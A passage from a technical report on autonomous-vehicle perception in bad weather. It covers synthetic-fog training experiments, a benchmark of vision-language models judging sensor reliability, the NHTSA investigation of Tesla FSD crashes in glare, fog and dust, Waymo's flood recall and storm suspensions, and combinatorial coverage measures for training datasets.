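| Detector trained on fog | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

The clear-weather detector lost 61% of its score in dense fog. Using software to remove the fog from the images recovered at best 40% to 50% of the loss at each fog density, while training on fog recovered nearly all of it. The software can sharpen what is still visible, but it can't restore a distant car that the fog has hidden. A detector trained on fog learns to use the faint outlines that are left.

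The fog-trained detector beat the clear-weather score in moderate fog. Panwar and colleagues suggest that fog hides distracting background while leaving the labelled vehicles visible, since none is more than 100 m away. In dense fog, visibility is 50 m and the advantage disappears.

Clearer-looking pictures did not reliably improve detection. After training on FogDrive, the neural network produced images much closer to the originals than the 2009 formula did, but the detector performed no better on them. By one standard measure of image quality, the formula's pictures were worse than the foggy ones, but their strong contrast probably helped the detector find the edges of vehicles. Developers should therefore judge fog removal by how many objects the car detects afterwards.

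The team trained a separate detector for each fog density and tested it at the same density, which gave training on fog an advantage in the comparison that it would not have in a real car. A car on the road would have to estimate the density and switch detectors, or use one detector for all densities.

A second experiment, on locating vehicles in three dimensions, supports using one detector. Training on a mixture of densities gave the best detection score in five of six comparisons. But the best and worst training sets differed by only about 3 to 5 points, and small differences are unreliable here because the researchers used scores on the test data to choose which saved version of each model to report.

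More data did not overcome the lidar's limits. With two and a half times as much data for each fog density, the lidar detector's score in dense fog fell slightly, from 78.3 to 75.8. The simulated lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 m in that fog. At that distance, only about 1.3% of a pulse's energy survives the round trip.

### Models that have to decide which sensor to trust

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model to interpret the scene and choose an action. Such a model needs to notice when a sensor has become unreliable. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real scenes from K-Radar. Each model received the camera image and top-down maps of the lidar and radar data.

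Some questions asked whether an object was fully visible, partly visible or invisible to one sensor. Others asked which sensor gave the most reliable view, where the danger was, or what the car should do. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three general models that were not trained on the benchmark.

| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How visible is the object to this sensor? | 43.6 | 54.5 | 34.2 |
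| Which sensor is most reliable? | 19.4 | 27.7 | 44.1 |
| Do the sensors agree? | 59.4 | 82.4 | 60.7 |
| Where is the risk? | 53.3 | 68.3 | 60.1 |
| What is the safe fallback action? | 92.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Is this path safe? | 54.5 | 72.3 | 79.2 |

The models nearly always chose a cautious action but often could not identify the danger or the sensor to rely on. Caution alone is of limited use, because a car that brakes for every patch of fog may cause a collision behind it, and one that slows without locating a pedestrian may still steer towards them. The high fallback scores may also be weak evidence of understanding, since a model that always picked the most cautious answer would do well on those questions.

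Bad weather did not lower every model's score. On the visibility questions, GPT-5 was right 39.6% of the time in clear weather and 53.6% in sleet, so part of its difficulty seems to be reading lidar and radar maps in any weather. The benchmark may favour some models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Qwen model helped write the questions and answers before people checked them. The general models in the table have successors that may do better.

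Yan and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model first on clear-weather questions, then on bad-weather ones. Its accuracy on the visibility questions in snow rose from 37.1% after the first stage to 63.5% after the second. The second stage also used a different training method, reinforcement learning, so the bad-weather data may not explain all of the improvement.

### Whether more sensors can replace more data

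The strongest evidence that sensors can replace training data comes from the adaptive method in Seeing Through Fog, which scored 81.5 in dense fog without training on any foggy examples. The simpler methods using the same sensors did worse than a camera alone, so most of the benefit depended on how the network combined the signals.

Radar helped less in FogDrive. When Panwar and colleagues added it to a detector that already used cameras and lidar, the score rose by 1.0 point in light fog, 1.3 in moderate fog and 0.8 in dense fog. If radar were making up for what the fog had hidden, the gain should have been largest in dense fog. The version with radar also trained for longer, which could account for some of the improvement. But the simulated radar faced only forwards and did not record how strongly objects reflect radio waves, so a better radar might help more.

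On ObsDriveBench's questions about risk and action, an untrained Qwen model averaged 65.9% with the camera picture alone and 67.5% when it was also given the lidar and radar maps. Two driving models gained less than half a point from the added maps.

A new sensor also needs its own training data. *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024) notes that several datasets for radar that measures height lack varied weather and scenes. Radar waves may pass through snow, but the roads, traffic and reflections around the car can differ from those in the training data. Developers therefore still need recordings from bad weather, which companies can collect through efforts such as Waymo's winter programme.

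Training data can't make up for a missing sensor, because software can't recover a signal that no sensor received. Software trained on foggy images can make better use of a faint image, but in dense enough fog the camera doesn't capture the pedestrian at all. This limit matters for any manufacturer that relies on fewer kinds of sensor, such as Tesla, which removed radar from its cars.

### How well synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog

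FogDrive trained and tested its detectors on fog generated by the same formula, so they may have learned features of the simulation that real fog lacks. To check for this problem, Mohamed and Huang added synthetic fog to 270,000 clear images from Waymo's public dataset. They trained one detector on the clear images, one on a single density of fog and one on five densities, then tested all three on 1,140 real foggy images from the Seeing Through Fog dataset.

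The clear-weather detector scored 6.5, the single-density detector 6.3 and the mixed-density detector 5.9. All the scores were very low, partly because the test images came from different cameras and countries. But the fog training should still have helped if the synthetic fog resembled real fog closely enough. The mixed-density detector had matched or beaten the clear-weather one in synthetic fog, so the synthetic test gave the wrong ranking.

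A detector trained on about 800 of the real foggy images scored 25.5 on others from the same collection. Training on synthetic fog first lowered that score by about half a point to a point. When the researchers used a learning rate ten times higher for the later training on real images, the score rose to as much as 26.1 with their own synthetic fog and 26.7 with an older synthetic set. This small gain is uncertain because they chose the best learning rate using the test images and compared the result with a real-only detector trained at the normal rate.

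In 440 side-by-side comparisons, people judged the new fog more realistic than the older fog 93% of the time, but it did not measurably improve detection. *SynFog* (2024) reports that more realistic synthetic fog helped models remove fog from real photographs, but FogDrive's results suggest that this benefit may not carry over to detection.

Results on ACDC are further evidence that training on real fog helps. On its foggy images, a network trained on clear images scored 46.4, one trained on synthetic fog scored 45.6, and one trained on both synthetic and real fog scored 51.2.

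Simulated snow has worked better for lidar. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *ReaLiTy and LADS*, trained a car detector on different sets of 4,000 lidar scans and tested it on scans of real snow from CADC.

| Training scans | Average precision for cars |
|---|---|
| Clear weather | 6.8 |
| Simulated snow | 28.4 |
| Half clear, half real snow | 32.6 |
| Half simulated, half real snow | 39.5 |
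| Real snow | 47.9 |

Training on simulated snow closed a little over half of the gap between the detector trained in clear weather and the one trained on real snow. Combining real snow scans with simulated snow also worked better than combining them with clear-weather scans. The real-snow detector had the added advantage of training on scans from the same sensor and region as the test, so poor simulation does not explain all of the remaining gap.

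For cameras in fog, the evidence supports using synthetic images to compare methods under controlled conditions, and perhaps for a first stage of training, but not using scores on those images to estimate how many vehicles a car will detect on a foggy road. FogDrive's finding that training on foggy images works better than removing the fog is plausible, but Panwar and colleagues say that results from their dataset need checking against real measurements. A few hundred labelled images of real fog would be enough for a first check, if some were taken at night.

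## Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. It relies entirely on cameras. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating nine crashes in which FSD was in use and conditions such as glare, fog or dust reduced visibility. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

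### From four crashes to nine

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering an estimated 2,410,002 cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, one of them fatal and another with a reported injury.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raises the count to nine crashes and 3,203,754 cars, which now include 2025 and 2026 models. The number of cars is an estimate of how many have FSD, whether or not they are faulty. The agency learned of seven of the nine crashes from mandatory crash reports or the media, and of the other two from Tesla. None came to it through an owner's complaint, according to NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). The agency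 is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

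On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) later extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. By early December 2026, no recall, closing report or answer from Tesla had become public.

### Warnings that came too late

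NHTSA's summaries give few details of individual crashes and do not break the nine crashes down by glare, fog and dust. The Verge (2024) reported that the fatal crash involved a Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, on 28 November 2023.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of more such crashes from Tesla's answers. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

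The alleged defect became narrower during the case. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined it as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. The 2026 documents define it as a failure to detect that the system's view has deteriorated and to warn the driver appropriately. Under the newer definition, cameras that can't see through fog are not a defect if the car detects the problem and alerts the driver in time. Both definitions leave out ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with.

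By a rough calculation, a driver travelling at 100 km/h (about 28 m/s) needs an alert about 97 m, or 3.5 seconds, before an obstacle to stop in time. The car travels 42 m if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and another 55 m while braking at 7 m/s². An alert one second before impact would be too late for this driver even to start braking. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise each condition, alert the driver and hand over control.

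In other proceedings, Tesla has argued that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, a news story reposted by FIPA. That warning describes the driver's duty fairly, but it doesn't tell the driver when the cameras have stopped working well. A person may see the road clearly while glare from low sun obscures a camera's view. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to act.

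### Software that judges the camera's view

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and dropped short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022. For this camera-only design, it developed a degradation detection system, software that checks whether the cameras' view is good enough for driving.

Such software has to trade missed hazards against false alarms. Suppose dangerous loss of visibility affects one minute of driving in 1,000. Over a million minutes, a detector that catches 90% of the bad minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones gives 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, and drivers would soon ignore it. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 999 but raise the number of missed bad minutes from 100 to 400.

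In 2024, a Tesla update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla may have done this because of too many false alarms, but it has not published its reasons. NHTSA has asked Tesla for those reasons and for information on any increase in missed hazards caused by its efforts to reduce false braking.

Tesla started work on a new version of the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, this version "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. The analysis implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six, and an earlier alert prevents a crash only if the driver responds. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned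 about missed and late warnings in both the updated system and the original.

In April 2025 Tesla announced another change, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, according to NHTSA's report closing the preliminary evaluation. The name suggests the software works from raw light readings instead of processed pictures. This could preserve detail around a low sun that ordinary processing loses. It would help much less with fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess whether photon-counting would have helped in each crash.

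Version 15 of FSD began reaching drivers in November 2026. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers but gives no baseline. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence that FSD improved in poor visibility. If glare, fog and dust caused 1% of the earlier interventions, the total could fall 25-fold without any improvement in those conditions, as long as interventions from other causes fell from 99% to 3% of the earlier total.

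### Crashes that Tesla could not reliably count

The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period under investigation. Without complaints from owners, the agency has little to check Tesla's records against.

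Tesla had a similar difficulty in a separate investigation into whether cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. Reuters (2026) reported that the company needed five more weeks to review thousands of records by hand for relevant incidents. If software had already tagged each record with what happened, a search would have found most of the incidents.

Without such tags, a company can't work out its error rate for each condition. Calculating a crash rate in fog requires both the number of crashes in fog and the number of miles driven in it. If a fleet has five crashes in a million foggy miles but only two are recorded as happening in fog, the calculated rate will be less than half the true one. NHTSA's request covers mileage by month, driving mode and car model, but not by visibility.

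Training data presents the same difficulty. Suppose a developer has ten million video clips, and thick fog appears in 0.01% of them, the share of North American driving that Bijelic and colleagues cite. Staff who labelled 10,000 clips at random would find about one of the 1,000 foggy clips, which is far too few to estimate the total or to check whether any of the foggy clips were recorded at night.

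Software could search all ten million clips, but the car's degradation detector would be the wrong tool because it would miss the same fog that it misses on the road. The developer would count the easy examples and miss the ones most worth training on. Matching each clip's time and place to weather-station records would provide a separate check for fog, and to the sun's position, a check for glare. Dust is harder to check because a passing lorry can raise a cloud that no weather station records.

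In one of the 15 public statements that NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and concludes that FSD can react safely to any scenario, however rare. At that pace the fleet would cover about 75 billion miles a year. If 0.01% of those miles were in thick fog, that would be 7.5 million miles. But a foggy mile becomes training data only if the car records it and a person or program selects it, so the size of the fleet is a poor guide to how well the data covers fog.

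The labelling problem NHTSA describes concerns crash records. It doesn't show that Tesla's training clips lack weather labels, though the agency has asked about those too.

### The case for cameras alone and the case for radar

In messages that Electrek published, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", and that a car with cameras alone would probably be safer than one with cameras and radar. The argument has some merit. When two sensors disagree, the software has to choose between them, and a stray radar echo from a bridge can make a car brake unnecessarily. In the experiment by Bijelic and colleagues, simple ways of combining cameras, lidar and radar did worse in dense fog than a camera alone.

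However, the best method in that experiment beat the camera in both clear weather and dense fog. Radar can still measure distance when glare or fog degrades the camera image, while lidar does so less reliably in fog.

Radar would probably have helped most in the crashes where FSD lost track of or never detected a vehicle ahead, because a car's metal body returns a strong echo. It might have helped less with the pedestrian, whose echo is weaker. Older car radars also tended to ignore stationary objects, to avoid braking for signs and bridges, and NHTSA does not specify in its summaries whether the vehicles ahead were moving.

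Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, replies that such radar is now widely available. It also reports that Tesla engineers had warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Electrek overstates Musk's concession when it writes that he "privately admitted radar-plus-vision is safer", since he was referring only to high-resolution radar. The better radar in the K-Radar dataset detected cars about as well in fog as in clear weather, which weakens the case for leaving radar out of new cars. This result does not show that the radar Tesla removed would have prevented these crashes.

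An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" might contain better evidence. Tesla gave it to NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation, and in its July letter the agency asked for the test records, technical reports and internal messages behind it. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title that it "almost certainly" analyzes situations that radar detects and cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, but the document's contents are not public, and its title is weak evidence of what Tesla knew.

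### Whether missing training data was to blame

The public record does not establish that a gap in training data caused any of the nine crashes. FSD might have been trained on too few recordings of, for example, a car's faint outline in dust, and so failed to recognise one that was visible in the image. Another possibility is that glare saturated the part of the image where the pedestrian stood, a sensor limit that more recordings could not overcome.

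NHTSA alleges that FSD failed to detect the loss of visibility or to warn of it in time. The allegation does not directly concern either of the two failures above, though this failure could accompany either one. The degradation detector could have learned from too few examples of glare or dust, which would be a separate gap in training data. Tesla could equally have set the detector's threshold too high, which new recordings would not fix.

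The material NHTSA has requested could help separate these explanations. Video from the crashes would show whether a person could make out the hazard. Detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare would show how much range the cameras lose in each condition. For two versions of the degradation software, the agency has also asked for the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in each, and the counts of correct and mistaken alarms. These figures would directly measure coverage for the software that judges the cameras' view, but not for the much larger body of data used to train FSD to drive.

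Tesla's answer on those datasets was due on 12 August, without an extension. Outsiders may never see it in full, because Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential and file a redacted public version. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that in other cases Tesla redacted the reasons why two of its cars were stopped in live traffic lanes, with driver assistance on, when people died.

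## Waymo robotaxis, flooded roads and winter weather

In the Tesla crashes, NHTSA alleges that the software failed to detect poor visibility or to warn of it in time. By contrast, a driverless taxi run by Alphabet's Waymo detected a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026 and drove into the water anyway.

### From San Antonio to a recall

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. The flood then swept it into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Earlier that month, another empty Waymo had got stuck in floodwater elsewhere in San Antonio.

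The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. On 24 April, its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 Waymo vehicles that can drive themselves without a person on board. Waymo owns them all, so it could apply the restrictions to the whole fleet at once.

According to the filing, the defect is that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The restrictions in effect narrowed the cars' operational design domain. They used weather-related limits and map changes to keep the fleet away from times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, but did not correct how the cars respond to a flooded lane.

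Waymo called this an interim remedy and told NHTSA that it was still developing the final one. NHTSA replied on 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had to describe its remedy in an amended report. No such report appears to have been public by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the cars now respond differently to deep water.

On 20 May, a month after the interim limits took effect, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta. Quartz (2026) reports that this happened before any official flood alert. Limits that rely on such alerts can't protect a car from a flood that comes before the alert. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* reports that Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

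### Deciding what to do about water of unknown depth

In the San Antonio accident, the software recognised the water and treated it as a possible danger. So training on more pictures of flooded roads, with the water outlined, might have improved detection without changing what the car did next.

Waymo gives no cause in its flood filing. One guess is that the software put too much weight on the danger of being hit from behind if the car stopped on a fast road, which would explain why the defect concerned only higher-speed roads. Waymo described a similar problem in a separate recall, over cars that drove into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it blamed "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the zone, or both.

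The choice between stopping and continuing depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep, *L* the harm from driving into deep water and *S* the harm from stopping. Stopping is better when

*p* × *L* > *S*, or *p* > *S*/*L*.

If driving into deep water is 100 times as harmful as stopping, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 1%. A car that detects every flood could still make the wrong choice if its software underestimates the chance that the water is deep, or if its designers overestimate the harm from stopping or underestimate the harm from driving into deep water.

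The same rule also produces many unnecessary stops. Suppose 100 cars each meet water that has a 5% chance of being too deep. All of them should stop, which saves about five cars but also stops about 95 that could have crossed. As with Tesla's visibility alerts, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better information about depth would reduce both.

### Finding examples with a known depth

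Ordinary recordings rarely contain the depth of floodwater. Muddy water hides the road, so a few centimetres can look the same as a metre in a camera image, and lidar and radar can't reliably measure the road beneath it. An annotator can outline the water but can't label its depth. Having a person review the recording would not settle whether the car should have crossed, though it is a useful check for other failures.

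Recordings of human drivers could even teach the wrong response. People often slow down and drive through shallow puddles, but very few drive a car with recording equipment into deep water. A policy that imitates them would mostly learn to slow down and continue, as the car in San Antonio did. Waymo has not disclosed whether its software learned the response this way.

A map of the dry road's elevation could supply the missing depth. If the water's edge is at an elevation of 10.0 m and the road dips to 9.4 m, still water is 60 cm deep at the lowest point. The estimate is less reliable in a strong current, where the surface may slope, or where the flood has washed away part of the road. Gauges at crossings that often flood could provide depth labels while cars record from a safe distance.

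Engineers could flood a dip in a test track to a known depth and send an empty car through it. Reproducing a current strong enough to carry the car away would be harder and more dangerous. A simulator avoids the danger and can place the same water surface over a road 10 cm below it and over one a metre below. Training on such pairs would teach a driving policy that it can't judge depth from the surface alone, and that it should stop unless it has other evidence of the depth. The simulator would still need to model accurately how a car moves when it starts to float.

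Waymo's cars could provide more examples each time they stop for water. If staff later found out how deep the water was, they could label the stop necessary or unnecessary. As in DAgger, these examples would come from situations the policy itself reaches.

### San Francisco on 18 November 2026

A storm in San Francisco caused many such stops. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo stopped near Oak and Cole streets, where water spouting from manhole covers had flooded two lanes. The car blocked one of the few passable lanes, as Barmann reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). Elsewhere in the city, a passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo that had pulled over more than ten times, and that he could no longer reach customer support.

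Waymo paused service across San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay at around 11 a.m. The company said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before the full stop, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). This account is plausible, and a smaller fleet would have left fewer cars to get stuck. But Focal News doesn't report how much Waymo reduced the fleet, and the remaining cars were still carrying passengers through flooded streets.

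Frazer said his trip began around 8:50 a.m., about two hours before the pause. The ten stops on that trip were a sign of trouble that Waymo could have acted on. Waymo could automatically suspend service when cars across its fleet stop for water, without waiting for an official warning. This would be especially useful in a storm like Atlanta's, where the flood came before the alert.

The cars on Oak Street stopped where other vehicles could get through, which is the opposite of the error in San Antonio. Stopping is usually safer for the passengers, but it can hold up everyone else, including emergency crews. The stops on Oak Street are also weak evidence that Waymo had corrected the fault, because the recall concerned faster roads. Human drivers misjudged the water too. Barmann reports that firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater at about 10:35 a.m.

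Each stop does more harm when many cars stop at once, because they block more streets and wait longer for help, so *S* in the formula above rises as more cars stop. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymos needed help that the company could not help them all. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles began having trouble. Frazer's failed attempts to reach support may reflect a similar shortage of staff, though one passenger's experience can't establish it.

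Waymo acted earlier when the next storms approached. On Sunday 22 November, it announced that it would pause Bay Area service from 4 a.m. the next day, citing forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the lost rides probably mattered less than usual.

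### Preparing for snow in stages

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) describes a longer programme for snow. The company had collected tens of thousands of miles of driving in snowy places, including upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It treats snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, on roads that may be snow-covered or icy.

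Waymo's software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when its tyres have less grip. Heaters and cleaning equipment keep the sensors clear. Engineers use closed courses to test how the cars respond to a loss of grip, and simulation to test rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Waymo then opens service in new places, with guidelines on which local conditions the cars will operate in.

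The closed-course tests are most relevant to San Antonio because they check what the car does after it recognises a hazard. Waymo's post also claims its cars already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. Six months later, a car that could drive in rain still responded wrongly to a flood caused by rain. A list of weather types can therefore miss the road conditions that weather creates.

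The snow mileage is also small for estimating how often rare failures occur. If the total was 50,000 miles with no serious failures, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about one per 17,000 miles, using the standard 95% upper limit of 3 divided by the number of miles. Waymo did not publish a breakdown by type of snow or time of day, so outsiders can't tell how many of the snow miles were on ice or at night.

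By late 2026 Waymo had reached two cities with snowy winters. It opened to selected riders in Denver on 1 September (Prentzel, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, 2026) and began driverless tests in Detroit in October (Kast and Grainer, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, 2026). In November, *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), a report by the radio station WJR, still described the Michigan winter as a future test.

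There is no clear public evidence that Waymo had carried passengers through snow without a human driver by early December 2026. If it suspends rides whenever snow settles, snow will remain outside its operational design domain even with Denver in its service area.

### What restricting service can and can't do

Restricting service is a sensible first response to a known gap in a car's abilities. It needs no new training data, and Waymo applied its flood limits within a day. More than seven months later, the company apparently still had no final remedy.

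Waymo often suspends service in storms, which leaves riders to find another way home when the roads are at their worst. In its post on snow, the company itself argues that people need reliable transport most in bad weather. In San Antonio, its cars were still driving without passengers three weeks after the flood, in what Navarro and Clayton describe as the company's longest pause there.

Suspending service can also prolong the gap in the data, because parked cars don't record flooded streets. Driving without passengers, as Waymo did in San Antonio, can provide some recordings at less risk. Fixed cameras and depth gauges at places that often flood could provide more without sending out a car.

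Weather restrictions cannot prevent every encounter with deep water. Forecasts cover whole districts, but a blocked drain or burst water main can flood a single street on a dry day. A car therefore needs to handle floods safely even when the weather is well within its permitted range.

A company also has to decide when to lift a restriction. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026, partly because of the construction-zone problem, and resumed after a software fix in June. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. ABC News gives no dates for the incidents, so it is unclear whether any happened after the fix. Tests in water of known depth would give stronger grounds for lifting the flood limits if they measured how often the cars enter deep water and how often they refuse to cross shallow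 water.

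## Measuring a dataset's coverage before deployment

Waymo's published list of weather its cars could handle included rain but not the floods that rain can cause. A developer can look for such omissions before deployment, starting with a list of the conditions in which the machine will be used. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, recommend testing combinations of conditions to find a model's operating envelope (the range in which it works acceptably) and to tell when the model is leaving it.

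### Listing and labelling the conditions

The list of conditions to check should be based on where the robot or vehicle will be used, not on the recordings. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), gives the example of a simulated vehicle tested in snow under cloudy skies and on dry roads in sunshine, but never in snow and sunshine together. A list based only on those tests could leave out that combination.

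For a household robot, a short list might have four factors:

- **Lighting:** daylight, low sun, a ceiling lamp or a dim lamp
- **Floor:** dark wood, pale tile or carpet
- **Clutter:** none, some or heavy
- **Room:** kitchen, living room or bedroom

Somebody then has to label every recording with these values, using definitions that two people would apply in the same way. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as diverse. One divided weather into three categories and another into nine. A light-meter reading would make "dim" more precise, but the collectors have to take it while recording. Of the 21 reviewed datasets that sampled the real world, 13 lacked details such as where and when the recording took place.

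A high rate of agreement between labellers can hide poor labels for rare conditions. Suppose two people each label 10% of the recordings as dim, and their labels agree on 90% of all recordings. Then each person labels as dim only half of the recordings that the other does. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only 0.44 in this case, where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues found that no chance-corrected measure of agreement was reported for any of the image datasets.

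### Counting missing combinations

Once the recordings have labels, a computer can count which combinations appear. Combinatorial coverage is

combinations present in the data / combinations possible,

for combinations of a chosen number of factors. The household list gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations of all four factors. There are far fewer pairs. Lighting forms 12 pairs with each of the other three factors, which makes 36, and those three factors form 9 pairs with one another in each of three ways, which makes 27. The total is 63.

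Each scene contains six of these pairs, but only one is a pair of light and floor. Covering all 12 pairs of light and floor therefore takes at least 12 scenes, and the table shows that 12 are enough. Each cell gives the clutter and the room for one scene.

| Lighting | Dark wood | Pale tile | Carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | None, kitchen | Some, living room | Heavy, bedroom |
| Ceiling lamp | Some, bedroom | Heavy, kitchen | None, living room |
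| Low sun | Heavy, living room | None, bedroom | Some, kitchen |
| Dim lamp | None, bedroom | Some, kitchen | Heavy, living room |

With 50 demonstrations per scene, 600 demonstrations would include every pair at least 50 times. Including all 108 combinations 50 times each would take 5,400 demonstrations.

The argument for checking only pairs comes from conventional software. Kuhn and colleagues cite studies in which one or two input values caused most failures, and progressively fewer required three or more. Learned policies may behave differently. The 12 scenes contain only 48 of the 135 possible three-way combinations, so they would not reveal a robot that fails only on heavily cluttered pale tiles under a dim lamp.

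A large dataset can still miss pairs of values. Suppose a team records 100,000 demonstrations that include all 13 values on the list, but records in kitchens only in daylight. Three of the 63 pairs are missing, so coverage is 95%, but the robot has no examples of a kitchen in the evening. Kuhn and colleagues examined nearly 7,500 tests of software for a NASA spacecraft, which engineers had chosen by judgement, and found that the tests also missed some pairs of input values.

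The number of recordings per pair also matters. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that one test is enough to expose many faults in ordinary software, but a model may need repeated examples to learn a condition. In their experiments, uneven counts sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding data did not always remove the effect. A developer should therefore publish the count for each pair, but there is no established minimum.

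### Comparing training data with the place of use

Some combinations on a list hardly ever occur, such as a tiled bedroom in a cold country, and their absence does little harm. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that compares two datasets directly. For training data and a sample from the place of use, it is

pairs in the sample but not in the training data / pairs in the sample.

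A result of 0 means that the training data contains every pair in the sample, and 1 means that it contains none of them.

*Assured Autonomy*, a set of NIST slides by Kuhn, applies the measure to software that looks for aircraft in satellite images. It compares a dataset of 21,151 images of Southern California with one of 10,849 images of Northern California. A model trained on the larger southern set did worse on northern images, while a model trained on the northern set did no worse on southern images. The southern set lacked 12% of the pairs in the northern set, but the northern set lacked only 2% of those in the southern set. The missing pairs are a plausible explanation for the difference in performance, though a single comparison can't rule out others.

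The measure gives every pair equal weight, however often it occurs. In the kitchen example, only 3 of 63 pairs are missing, but if the robot does 30% of its work in kitchens outside daylight hours, 30% of the scenes it encounters contain a missing pair. The share of scenes affected is more useful to a buyer than the share of pairs missing.

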